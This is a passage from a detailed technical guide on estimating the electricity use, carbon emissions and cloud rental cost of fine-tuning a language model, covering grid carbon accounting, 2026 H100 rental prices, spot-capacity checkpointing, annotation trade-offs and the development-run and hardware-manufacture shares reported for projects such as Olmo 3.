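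Dodge and colleagues counted only GPU electricity, so their emissions in kilograms are too low, but the percentage savings are barely affected. The savings from shifting jobs in time are upper limits, because the simulation was given the carbon intensity of every five-minute interval in advance and assumed that pausing a job had no overhead. *On the Effectiveness of the 'Follow-the-Sun' Strategy in Mitigating the Carbon Footprint* (2025), a later study of moving jobs between regions as their electricity becomes cleaner, mistakenly describes the same savings as a lower bound. Solar power has grown a great deal since 2020, which has probably widened the daily swings in carbon intensity in some regions, so the percentages need to be recalculated with recent data.

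### Gross and net emissions in Iowa

Everything so far concerns the electricity on the local grid. Market-based accounting instead uses the contracts a cloud provider may have with wind or solar farms. Patterson and colleagues give both figures for Google's data centre in Iowa. The local grid emitted 0.478 kg per kilowatt-hour, which they call the gross figure. For the net figure, they subtracted the clean energy Google had bought on the same grid in each hour from the data centre's consumption in that hour. Because Google had bought a lot of wind power there, the net figure averaged 0.080 kg in December 2020.

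The 8-billion-parameter run would therefore emit 202 kg gross or 34 kg net, although it uses the same electricity in both cases. Comparing a gross figure with a net one is misleading. Patterson and colleagues describe Iowa's electricity as 5.4 times better than the American average, but they divide the gross national figure of 0.429 kg by the net Iowa figure. On gross figures alone, the Iowa grid was 11% worse than average.

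Google's hourly method is much stricter than ordinary market-based accounting, which lets a company match its purchases to its consumption over a whole year. Under annual matching, surplus solar power from July can offset electricity used on a winter night. A company can also buy certificates, which give it the right to claim units of renewable generation without buying the electricity itself. Oladimeji (2026), in *Microsoft Reports 25% Rise in CO₂ Emissions Amid Data Center Expansion*, writes that Microsoft attributed most of that rise to its decision to stop using such certificates and invest in new projects instead. That change may well be better for the climate, even though it raised Microsoft's reported emissions.

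### Should purchased clean energy count?

Supporters of counting renewable electricity purchases argue that they help to build wind and solar farms. Developers want a guaranteed buyer before they build, and S&P Global (2026) credits Google's long-term contracts with helping to finance dozens of projects. Companies would have less reason to sign such contracts if doing so did not change their reported emissions. Supporters also point out that market-based accounting is meant to describe the electricity a company has paid for, not to trace the electricity that physically reaches it.

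Dodge and colleagues object that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy". They argue that customers should choose regions by the state of the grid, since a contract signed elsewhere doesn't change which power station responds to their job. Some purchases also pay for existing wind farms that would have run anyway. And unless everyone keeps careful records, the company that bought wind power and a neighbour who calculates emissions from the grid average can both claim the same power.

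For a single training run, the location-based figure is the better one to put first, because the provider signs its energy contracts for its whole business and one more 42-hour job doesn't increase the output of its wind farms. The market-based figure is still worth giving next to it, because a provider that keeps its promise to match all its consumption will eventually have to buy more when its customers use more. But readers can't use a market-based figure of zero to compare the energy use of training methods or the carbon intensity of electricity in different regions.

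### The GHG Protocol's revision

Most large companies calculate their emissions by the rules of the GHG Protocol, a non-profit partnership. Its 2015 Scope 2 guidance, which covers purchased electricity, requires companies to report the location-based figure, and also the market-based figure wherever they have contracts to base it on. The rules apply to company totals, but they also affect people who rent GPUs, because providers generally use these rules to produce the emissions figures they give customers.

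In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed a method close to Google's. Large companies would have to match their clean power contracts to their consumption hour by hour, using only sources that could plausibly deliver power to them. Consumption without a matching contract would be counted at the emission rate of unclaimed electricity or, if that was unknown, the rate of fossil fuel plants. Smaller organisations could continue with annual matching.

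GHG Protocol's consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses by the end of January 2026. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for hourly matching, particularly among companies and industry groups, while campaign groups and academics were split. Many respondents feared that the cost and difficulty would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all. Others thought that matching by hour and place was essential if purchases were to finance new capacity where it was needed. An open letter published by Clean Air Task Force (2026) concedes that the proposal would make zero emissions harder to report and calls this "a strength rather than a defect". Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the totals largely reflect the views of those who would have to carry out the matching.

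In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its technical working group to develop several market-based approaches rather than one. GHG Protocol (2026) also announced that it would merge its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization, with a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028. According to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*, the working group planned to meet in September 2026 to review the responses. The 2015 guidance, including annual matching, therefore still applies in late 2026. For companies that want to go further in the meantime, the GHG Protocol recommends reporting physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

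Hourly matching is spreading. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Google already tracks its purchases with hourly certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*), but its results show that hourly matching is difficult to achieve. S&P Global puts the carbon-free share of electricity at Google's data centres at 65% in 2025, down from 66% the year before, as their consumption grew by 38%.

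### The example's emissions

With the Olmo 3 site's values, the example comes to:

Energy for the whole data centre: 352 kWh × 1.2 = 422 kWh

Emissions: 422 kWh × 0.332 kg = 140 kg

This is a location-based estimate, equal to about 12% of one passenger's emissions on a return flight between San Francisco and New York. The table keeps the energy at 422 kWh and changes only the carbon intensity of the electricity. The figure for India, where coal supplies roughly three-quarters of the electricity, is approximate.

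| Electricity | kg per kWh | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, average | 0.036 | 15 kg |
| France, as implied by BLOOM | 0.057 | 24 kg |
| Google's Iowa site, net | 0.080 | 34 kg |
| Olmo 3 site, Texas | 0.332 | 140 kg |
| US average, Guidi and colleagues | 0.369 | 156 kg |
| US average, as used in 2019 | 0.433 | 183 kg |
| Google's Iowa site, gross | 0.478 | 202 kg |
| India, average | about 0.7 | about 295 kg |

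The same run would emit roughly 19 times as much in India as in Sweden. By comparison, going from the lowest PUE in the earlier table to the highest raises emissions by 45%.

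## Turning GPU-hours into a cloud bill

At prices quoted during 2026, the example's 337 GPU-hours would cost between about $680 and $3,730. Every price is for an H100, and the electricity and emissions barely change. Most of the difference comes from the rental terms, such as how soon the customer wants the chips and whether the provider can take them back.

### Ways of renting the same chip

On-demand capacity is the simplest to use and usually the most expensive. The customer starts a machine when they need it and pays until they switch it off. In April 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) charged $55.04 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $6.88 per GPU, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Google's equivalent at $88.49 an hour in July, or $11.06 per GPU. Customers can't always get machines at these rates. InfoQ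 (2026) quotes a practitioner who could rarely start AWS's large GPU machines on demand and saw prepaid blocks as the only way to use them.

Reserved capacity is cheaper per hour because the customer promises to pay for a year or more. A one-year commitment cut the AWS rate to $43.34 an hour, or to $34.68 if the customer also committed to one family of machines. A year at the lower rate costs about $304,000, so reserving makes sense for a company that trains constantly but not for a single 42-hour run.

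A prepaid block is a better fit for one run. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* explains that AWS customers can book a block up to eight weeks ahead, for a day to several weeks. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.19 per H100-hour in the US, with a revision due in October. Blocks come in whole days, so a 42-hour run needs two days on eight GPUs and costs $1,993, compared with $1,749 for the hours it uses. Customers get no refund for finishing early. In AWS's worked example, a customer who books four machines for 48 hours and switches them off an hour early still pays the reservation fee for all 192 machine-hours. Finishing late is worse, because AWS starts shutting the machines down 30 minutes before the block ends, and a run loses any progress it hasn't saved by then.

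Google has two similar schemes. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed $5.20 per H100-hour for a reservation with fixed dates, which the customer pays for in full. The "flex-start" rate was $4.79, less than half the on-demand rate that IntuitionLabs gives for the same machine. Flex-start customers wait until Google has capacity and pay only for what they use.

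The number of GPUs in a machine matters for smaller jobs. Both companies charge the same rate per GPU for machines with one H100 as for machines with eight, but Google Cloud offers its smaller machines only as flex-start or spot capacity. Some of the largest specialist AI clouds no longer rent even a single eight-GPU server, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The LoRA version of the example needs about 225 GPU-hours and fits on one H100, where it would take nine days and cost $1,078 at the flex-start rate. Someone who could rent only an eight-GPU machine would need to split the work across all eight GPUs, because leaving seven idle would raise the bill to $8,622.

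### What a GPU-hour figure leaves out

Storage adds little to the cost of a run this size. To resume training an 8-billion-parameter model, you need a saved copy of about 80 gigabytes, which holds the weights and two running averages per weight. At the rates in *AI Cloud pricing*, from the specialist AI cloud Nebius, ten copies would cost about $60 a month on the shared file system or $11 in object storage. Downloading the finished model from object storage would cost about 22 cents. Other providers may charge more for moving data out, so it is worth checking that price before choosing one if you have terabytes of scans or recordings.

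Idle time can cost much more. Charges begin when the machine starts, so the customer pays while installing software, copying the text and testing the set-up. If the run crashes at 6 p.m. and nobody restarts it until 9 a.m. the next day, those 15 hours on eight H100s cost $540 at $4.50 per GPU-hour, over a third of the price of the training.

### What interruptions cost on spot capacity

Spot capacity, also called pre-emptible, is a provider's spare capacity, which it withdraws when another customer will pay more. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* listed spot prices for AWS's eight-H100 machine from $16.04 an hour in May 2026, or $2.01 per GPU, 71% below the on-demand rate. Nebius advertises spot H100s from $0.79 an hour, but the price can change every 15 minutes, even during a run. Google changes its spot prices at most once every 30 days. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists discounts of 60% to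 91% on most machines and smaller discounts on machines with H100s. Google Cloud's *Consumption options* recommends spot capacity for pretraining and fine-tuning if the job can tolerate interruptions.

A job can tolerate them if it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume. Each interruption then costs the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time taken to restart:

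Extra hours = checkpoints × time to save one + interruptions × (half the interval + restart time)

Suppose the 42-hour run saves a checkpoint every hour, each save pauses training for two minutes, and a restart takes 15 minutes. With four interruptions, saving takes 1.4 hours and the interruptions add another 3 hours. The run grows by about a tenth, to 372 GPU-hours. At $2.01 per GPU-hour, it costs about $750, compared with $2,320 for the uninterrupted run on demand. Emissions also rise by up to a tenth.

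Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost to an interruption but adds pauses. The best interval between saves is roughly the square root of (2 × save time × average time between interruptions). With two-minute saves and an interruption every ten hours on average, that gives 49 minutes. Without checkpoints, a 42-hour run interrupted at that rate would have less than a 2% chance of finishing in one attempt.

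Assuming four interruptions may be pessimistic. DoiT lists a disruption rate below 5% for the AWS machine. If that follows AWS's usual definition, AWS reclaimed fewer than one in twenty of these machines over a month, and most two-day runs would finish without interruption. The rate doesn't measure how long a customer would wait to get a machine. Restarts can also add more than the 15 minutes assumed here. The Beam team used about 17% more GPU-hours for the same work because its jobs ran slowly after restarts.

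### H100 prices in 2026

H100 rental prices fell for more than two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps to arrange rentals, surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that the typical price range for a one-year contract fell from $2.70–$3.40 per GPU-hour in early 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025. By March 2026 the range had risen to $2.00–$2.70, and on-demand capacity had sold out. Demand from AI agents and video generation had taken up the spare capacity, while rising memory prices had made new servers more expensive and delayed some of them. Most people in the market had expected Nvidia's newer chips to push H100 prices down.

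AWS prices followed a similar path. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances accelerated by NVIDIA* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% in the on-demand price of H100 machines. AWS then raised the price of prepaid blocks by about 15% in January 2026 and, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), by about 20% more in July. Not every machine's price changed by those amounts. An eight-H100 block in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025 and $41.53 in August 2026, a rise of 32%.

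Nebius charged $3.50 an hour for an on-demand H100 in 2024. It raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, and its price list still showed $4.50 in late November. The H100 cost 29% more to rent than it had two years earlier, although Nvidia had since released faster chips.

Indexes of the whole market give lower figures and don't agree with each other. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals at specialist AI clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures cover different providers and the first gives more weight to large rentals, so the gap isn't simply the discount that customers negotiate. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that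 a third index, from the trading platform Ornn, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. By comparison, the completed-rentals index would have been about $2.62 in mid-September, judging by its 4.6% rise over the next 30 days.

The newest evidence on GPU rental prices is mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November, up 2.1% in a week. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A hospital renting eight GPUs for two days is too small a customer to negotiate a discount, so its budget should use the advertised price of a provider with capacity on the dates it needs.

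| H100 rate | Date in 2026 | Per GPU-hour | 337 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS spot, lowest listed by DoiT, before interruptions | May | $2.01 | $680 |
| Completed rentals, from EconoTimes | October | $2.74 | $920 |
| Implied rental price, from EconoTimes | November | $2.95 | $990 |
| Median advertised rate, from EconoTimes | October | $3.53 | $1,190 |
| Nebius, on demand | November | $4.50 | $1,520 |
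| Google Cloud, flex-start | September | $4.79 | $1,610 |
| AWS, prepaid block in the US | August | $5.19 | $1,750 |
| AWS on demand, from Holori | April | $6.88 | $2,320 |
| Google on demand, from IntuitionLabs | July | $11.06 | $3,730 |

### Why the bill says little about carbon

The example's 422 kWh would cost $51 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American price that Strubell and colleagues used in 2019, and $76 at 18 cents. Electricity therefore accounts for 3% to 8% of a bill of $920 to $1,520. The rest pays for the chips, the building, the staff and the provider's profit, none of which depends much on how local power stations generate electricity.

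In August 2026, AWS's block price for an H100-hour was $4.72 in both Stockholm and Mumbai, so the example would cost $1,591 in either city, even though the average Indian grid is 19 times as carbon-intensive as the average Swedish grid. Stockholm was also 9% cheaper than the American regions.

The chip that costs less for a job can use more electricity. The same AWS list has older A100s at $1.475 an hour. The example would need 1,068 hours on them at 40% utilisation, which comes to $1,575, or $174 (about 10%) less than on H100s. At the A100's rated 400 watts, those hours would use 427 kWh, about 80% more than the 236 kWh for the H100s at their rated 700 watts.

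Dollar figures from different years are no easier to compare. In August 2026, Google's list prices for the V100 and P100 were $2.48 and $1.46 an hour, the same on-demand rates that Strubell and colleagues used seven years earlier. But an H100 on flex-start costs about twice as much per hour as that V100 and has about eight times its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar can buy about four times as much computation on the newer chip.

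### Paying by the token

Some services charge for fine-tuning by the token. The customer uploads examples, picks a model and pays for the number of tokens in the file times the number of passes through it. The provider chooses the hardware and bears the cost of setting it up. Other managed services still charge for time, such as Google Cloud, which bills custom training by the machine-hour (*Agent Platform pricing*), so a customer there still needs to estimate GPU-hours.

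Three passes over 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each come to 15 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them with LoRA would take about 20 minutes on an H100, by the operations rule, and cost $1.50 at Nebius's rate. Two hours of installing, copying and testing would add $9. A training service would charge $7.50 at an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, chosen for easy arithmetic, and the customer would skip the set-up.

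Renting costs about 10 cents per million tokens once the machine is running, so under these assumptions it becomes cheaper than the service above roughly 23 million tokens. At 10 billion tokens, the service would cost $5,000, over three times the price of renting H100s for full training. Small jobs may not reach 40% utilisation, which would raise the break-even point a little, as would counting the cost of the customer's own time.

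Per-token billing also makes emissions harder to estimate, because the invoice doesn't show GPU-hours or, usually, the type of chip. The customer can work out the number of operations from the model's size and the token count, but has to guess the other inputs to the estimate.

### Spending the money on annotation instead

Computing isn't the only thing a fixed budget can buy. Bai, Ritter and Xu (2021), in *Pre-train or Annotate?*, asked whether someone adapting a model should pretrain it on text from the new domain or pay people to label more examples of the task. They wrote the choice as a budget constraint:

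X_a × C_a + X_p × C_p ≤ B

Here X_a is the amount of text annotated, C_a is the annotation cost per unit of text, X_p is the number of pretraining hours, C_p is the cost per hour, and B is the budget. The best plan is the combination of annotation and pretraining within the budget that gives the highest score on the task.

The tasks were to find the names of things such as chemicals and equipment in descriptions of laboratory procedures, and to identify how they were related. The text came from laboratory protocols, biomedical papers and chemical patents. Undergraduates labelled it for $13 an hour. Dividing each budget by the number of sentences it paid for gives a cost of about 44 cents per sentence for the protocols, 60 cents for the patents and $1.02 for the papers.

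Bai and colleagues rented a Google TPU v3 unit at $8 an hour for pretraining. ProcBERT, which they trained from scratch on procedural text, took 74 hours and cost $620, including storage and auxiliary machines. Proc-RoBERTa, which they made by further training a general model, took 95 hours and cost about $800. They also estimated a cost of $1,340 for SciBERT, an existing scientific model, by multiplying its seven days of training by the hourly rate.

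Continued pretraining of Proc-RoBERTa oddly cost more than training ProcBERT from scratch. ProcBERT processed about 79 billion tokens, judging by its batch sizes and step counts. Proc-RoBERTa followed the recipe of Gururangan and colleagues, which implies about 13 billion. It therefore took longer to process about a sixth of the text, using the same type of hardware but different software. The price difference probably reflects low utilisation in one code base and shouldn't discourage anyone from continued pretraining.

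The table compares the two main strategies for finding names. In one, the whole budget goes on annotation for BERT-large, a free general model. In the other, $620 goes on ProcBERT and the rest on annotation. The models could also learn from examples already labelled in another kind of text. Scores are F1, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

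| New domain (existing labelled text) | Budget | Annotation only | ProcBERT and annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents (papers) | $700 | 93.3, with 1,166 sentences | 91.1, with 133 sentences |
| Patents (papers) | $1,500 | 94.1, with 2,500 sentences | 94.7, with 1,466 sentences |
| Patents (papers) | $2,300 | 94.8, with 3,833 sentences | 95.2, with 2,800 sentences |
| Protocols (patents) | $700 | 73.2, with 1,590 sentences | 72.4, with 181 sentences |
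| Protocols (patents) | $1,500 | 73.5, with 3,409 sentences | 75.2, with 2,000 sentences |
| Protocols (patents) | $2,300 | 74.1, with 5,227 sentences | 75.9, with 3,818 sentences |

At $700, annotation alone scored best in all six combinations of old and new domain. At $1,500, ProcBERT scored best in all six, but two of them didn't have enough labelled sentences to spend $1,500 on annotation, so those comparisons are incomplete. The results for relations were similar at the two lower budgets and less consistent at $2,300, where BERT-large scored best in one combination and Proc-RoBERTa in another.

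The crossover was at about $1,085 for patents and $775 for protocols. Without labelled text from another domain, it stayed at $1,085 for patents but rose to $1,395 for protocols, which cover a wider range of procedures and so need more examples. When the two strategies scored about the same overall, ProcBERT did better on names that hadn't appeared in the labelled examples, and BERT-large did better on names that had. This fits the budget results, since annotation covers the common names first and then adds less and less.

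The prices are out of date, but the method works with current ones. At the patent crossover, $1,085 bought either 1,808 labelled sentences or ProcBERT plus 775, so pretraining cost as much as labelling about 1,030 sentences, or $620. If doctors did the labelling, at several times $13 an hour, those sentences would cost far more, and pretraining would pay off at a smaller number of them. Cheaper labelling by a language model would favour annotation if it were accurate enough. Several tasks can also share one pretrained model and divide its cost. The study compared small models on two tasks and assumed the engineer's salary was the same for both options, so its dollar thresholds don't transfer to an 8-billion-parameter model.

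Bai and colleagues also estimated emissions of 87 kg for ProcBERT, which is probably about twice the correct figure. They multiplied 283 watts by the TPU v3 unit's eight cores, but Patterson and colleagues had measured 283 watts per chip, and each chip has two cores.

### Renting or buying

Strubell and colleagues estimated that buying the hardware for their LISA project would have cost $145,000, assuming eight-card GTX 1080 Ti servers at $20,000 each. Electricity would have added $9,870. Buying would have been cheaper than renting on demand but 50% more expensive than renting pre-emptible capacity. The comparison is between cheap desktop cards and rented data-centre P100s.

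An H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, excluding the server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in the comparison. With a $30,000 card and electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, an owner would break even with renting at $4.50 an hour after about 6,900 hours of use, or with renting at $2.74 after 11,600 hours. That is nine to sixteen months of constant use, or 20 to 34 runs like the example per card. Including the rest of the server, the space and the staff would lengthen the break-even time. A department that used its cards a quarter of the time would need at least three years to break even.

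The decision therefore depends heavily on how long a card stays useful. The investor Michael Burry has argued that big technology companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years, as 정 recounts. The H100's record so far suggests otherwise. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before, in some cases through 2028. This benefited people who bought in 2023, though they couldn't have been sure it would happen, but someone buying in late 2026 is paying for an older chip just as reports of unsold servers appear.

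Strubell and colleagues proposed that funding agencies build computing centres for many universities to share. Sharing reduces the main weakness of buying hardware, which is that it can sit idle, because one group can train models when another doesn't need the machines. Location matters more for a shared centre than for a cloud customer, because the centre will draw on its local grid for as long as the hardware lasts, while the customer can move the next run to a cleaner grid.

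## Development runs, hardware manufacture and later use

The three formulas estimate the energy, emissions and cloud cost of a single run. For the 8-billion-parameter example, these are 422 kWh, 140 kg and about $1,500, provided the run works the first time and the team already knows which text and settings to use. A fuller estimate can also include trials and failed runs, the computing used to generate synthetic training data, hardware manufacture, a share of the base model's training, and the electricity the finished model uses to answer questions.

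### The Olmo 3 accounts

The most detailed published account is for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (May 2026), Morrison, Smith and Strubell logged GPU power more than once a second and converted the readings into emissions using the same Texas factors as the example. The whole project used about 12.3 million kWh and emitted 4,251 tonnes.

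| Part of the project | GPU-hours | CO2e (tonnes) | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.49 million | 647 | 15% |
| Development runs | 6.85 million | 2,757 | 65% |
| Synthetic data generation | 4.87 million | 675 | 16% |
| Hardware manufacture | – | 172 | 4% |

Excluding data generation, development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours. Counting only the final runs would therefore underestimate GPU-hours by a factor of 5.6. The factor for emissions is slightly lower, at 5.3, because the GPUs drew slightly less power during development. Including data generation and hardware manufacture raises the emissions factor to 6.6.

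The data-generation figure is the least certain of the three computing figures. The team generated these training examples on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee with AMD processors, and assumed that each half of a processor drew 200 watts. The calculation gives 675 tonnes only with the overhead and carbon intensity of the Texas site. Tennessee gets much of its electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, so the true figure may be lower.

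Development dominated some stages far more than others:

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | All runs (GPU-hours) | Development share | All runs ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 299,635 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | 1,947 | 67,269 | 97.1% | 35 |
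| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 91.8% | 12 |

Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text, and preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each stage has its own settings and data to test. The final pretraining run takes more GPU-hours than many experiments combined, but a final preference run takes only a few hundred, so the team can try dozens of alternatives.

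### Why reasoning models take more energy to train

Each size of Olmo 3 comes in two versions built from the same base model, one that follows instructions and one that reasons at length before answering. At 32 billion parameters, getting from the base model to the finished reasoning model used 98,464 kWh, about 17 times the 5,659 kWh used for the instruction model. Generating answers during reinforcement learning accounted for 85,817 kWh, or 87%, of the reasoning model's 98,464 kWh.

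When a model trains on existing text, the chip can process all the tokens in a passage in parallel. When the model generates text, it has to run once for every token because each new token depends on the ones before it, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. The reasoning models generated more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, up to a limit of 32,768, over many rounds of training. Generating a set of answers took about eight times as long as training on them. The trainer then processed 18.7 billion tokens for the reasoning model, compared with 564 million for the instruction model.

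The 87% share for answer generation relies on an estimated power draw. The paper's four figures for generation all work out to 600 watts per GPU, which suggests a fixed assumption. The conclusion would still hold at 400 watts, with generation accounting for 82%. The 17-fold gap is less robust. The gap is only 1.8-fold for the 7-billion-parameter models, and the 17-fold figure excludes 24,864 kWh of fine-tuning on worked reasoning that both larger models shared. Counting that stage for both reduces the gap to fourfold.

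The operations rule is too inaccurate for planning such a run. A forward pass over 18.7 billion tokens would take a 32-billion-parameter model about 340 GPU-hours at an H100's peak speed, but generation took 68,500. Answers that the team discarded before training may explain some of the difference, but most of it must come from low utilisation. A hospital that wants to use reinforcement learning should first time how long the model takes to generate a few hundred answers. Reinforcement learning used more energy than preference optimisation alone, but it raised Olmo 3's scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 on complex reasoning.

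### Development shares in other projects

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same family, found a much smaller share. It reported emissions of 493 tonnes for a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters: 312 from final runs, 159 from 813 development runs and 22 from hardware manufacture. It put development emissions at about 50% of those from training.

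*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* compares that 50% with its own 82.2%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 50% is development divided by final runs, while the 82.2% is development divided by the total. Development took 41% of total GPU-hours in the earlier project, so its share has doubled. The emissions totals are not directly comparable either, because Morrison and colleagues counted only GPU power and building overhead. Applying the factor of 1.74 for other computing equipment would raise their 493 tonnes to about 840. With that adjustment, Olmo 3 emitted five times as much as the earlier series, not roughly eight times as the later paper states.

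Company accounts also suggest that final training runs take up a minority of research computing spending, as with Olmo 3. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the research computing budgets of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs, assuming a utilisation rate and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Final runs came to an estimated 22.6% of the budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%.

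These shares have wide margins of error. One video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and the company's share falls to 12.2% without it. The budgets also cover synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Olmo 3's final runs account for 16% of its computing emissions if data generation is included, which is within the same range.

Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

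### How much a small team should add

A team adapting a model starts with far more of the work already done than MiniMax does. Somebody else has chosen the architecture, built the tokeniser and found settings that keep training stable, and often someone has also published a recipe for adaptation. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), about a 3-billion-parameter model called SmolLM3, recommends starting from a proven design for this reason. Even so, the SmolLM3 team had to restart a run of 11 trillion tokens after the first trillion. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, experiments and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run.

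Research and development accounted for an even smaller share in an older project. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) describes four Arabic models with up to 13 billion parameters. Research and development took 16,800 A100-hours, compared with 60,100 for the final runs.

The Noor project emitted 36.5 tonnes, and 35% of that came from outside the main training. Flights made up 18% of the total, data storage 12%, research and development 4%, and staff computers and screens about 1%. Research and data processing used 22% of the electricity, but research had a small share of emissions because most of it ran in Luxembourg, where electricity emitted 60 grams per kilowatt-hour. Most of the training ran in the United Arab Emirates, where the figure was 600. Four scientists each made three return trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi, and each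 trip emitted 527 kg per person, nearly four times as much as the example's training run.

The table applies each project's ratio of total to final GPU-hours to the example, at $4.50 per GPU-hour. The last row uses the 24 jobs that Strubell and colleagues suggested for tuning a model to a new dataset, far fewer than the 4,789 they ran to develop a new model.

| Basis | All runs ÷ final runs | GPU-hours | CO2e | Bill |
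|---|---|---|---|---|
| One successful run | 1 | 337 | 140 kg | $1,520 |
| Noor | 1.28 | 431 | 179 kg | $1,940 |
| SmolLM3 | at least 1.5 | 506 | 210 kg | $2,280 |
| Earlier OLMo models | 1.7 | 573 | 238 kg | $2,580 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 | 1,890 | 786 kg | $8,510 |
| 24 equal runs | 24 | 8,090 | 3,360 kg | $36,400 |

The Olmo 3 ratio is relevant to adaptation even though its developers were designing a general model, because the stages most like adaptation, mid-training and fine-tuning, had even higher ratios of 40 and 14 respectively. The ratio also depends as much on the size of the final run as on the experiments. A team that tries 50 settings on a four-hour LoRA job has a ratio of 51 but has used only 204 GPU-hours.

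Listing the planned trials is a better approach. In the example, ten trials on 5% of the text each would add half a run, and a full run that fails halfway would add another half. That doubles the total to 674 GPU-hours, 280 kg and about $3,030. After the project, the team can replace the multiplier with the total from the cloud invoice, which lists every hour rented, including failed runs. A single line could report that total alongside the hours for the final run.

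### Manufacturing the hardware

Embodied emissions are those from making the hardware, and the usual way to count them is to spread them over its working life. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* uses 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, a rate that Morrison and colleagues derived as follows:

3,700 kg per eight-GPU server ÷ 8 = 463 kg per GPU

463 kg ÷ (4 years × 8,760 hours) = 0.013 kg per GPU-hour

At this rate, the example's 337 hours add 4.4 kg from manufacture, or 3% of the 140 kg from electricity. On the Swedish grid, where electricity for the run would emit only 15 kg, manufacture would account for more than a fifth of the combined total.

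The rate is uncertain because the 3,700 kg figure comes from a study of BLOOM, which ran on an older generation of servers. The rate also assumes every GPU is in use for every hour of its four years. Halving that use would double the rate, while keeping the hardware for six years would cut it to 0.009 kg. The rate leaves out the data centre building and the disposal of old equipment.

Both Olmo papers criticize chip makers for not publishing manufacturing figures, but Nvidia now publishes them. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg for a board with eight H100s, or 164 kg per GPU. Memory chips account for 42% of this, other chips (including the processors) for 25%, and cooling parts for 18%. Nvidia commissioned the study, and a third party reviewed it. Spread over four years of constant use, the total is 0.005 kg per GPU-hour. This excludes the rest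 of the server, which would have to account for nearly 2,400 kg for the older total to be right.

Manufacturing emissions also change with each generation of chips. NVIDIA gives 2,274 kg for the equivalent board with B200s, 73% more than for the H100 board. Because the newer board has 2.25 times the peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, its manufacturing emissions per operation would be about 23% lower at the same utilisation and lifespan. These uncertainties have little effect on the carbon footprint of a run on an average grid. Manufacturing accounts for a much larger share of other environmental damage, such as toxic pollution and the use of metals.

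### Use after release

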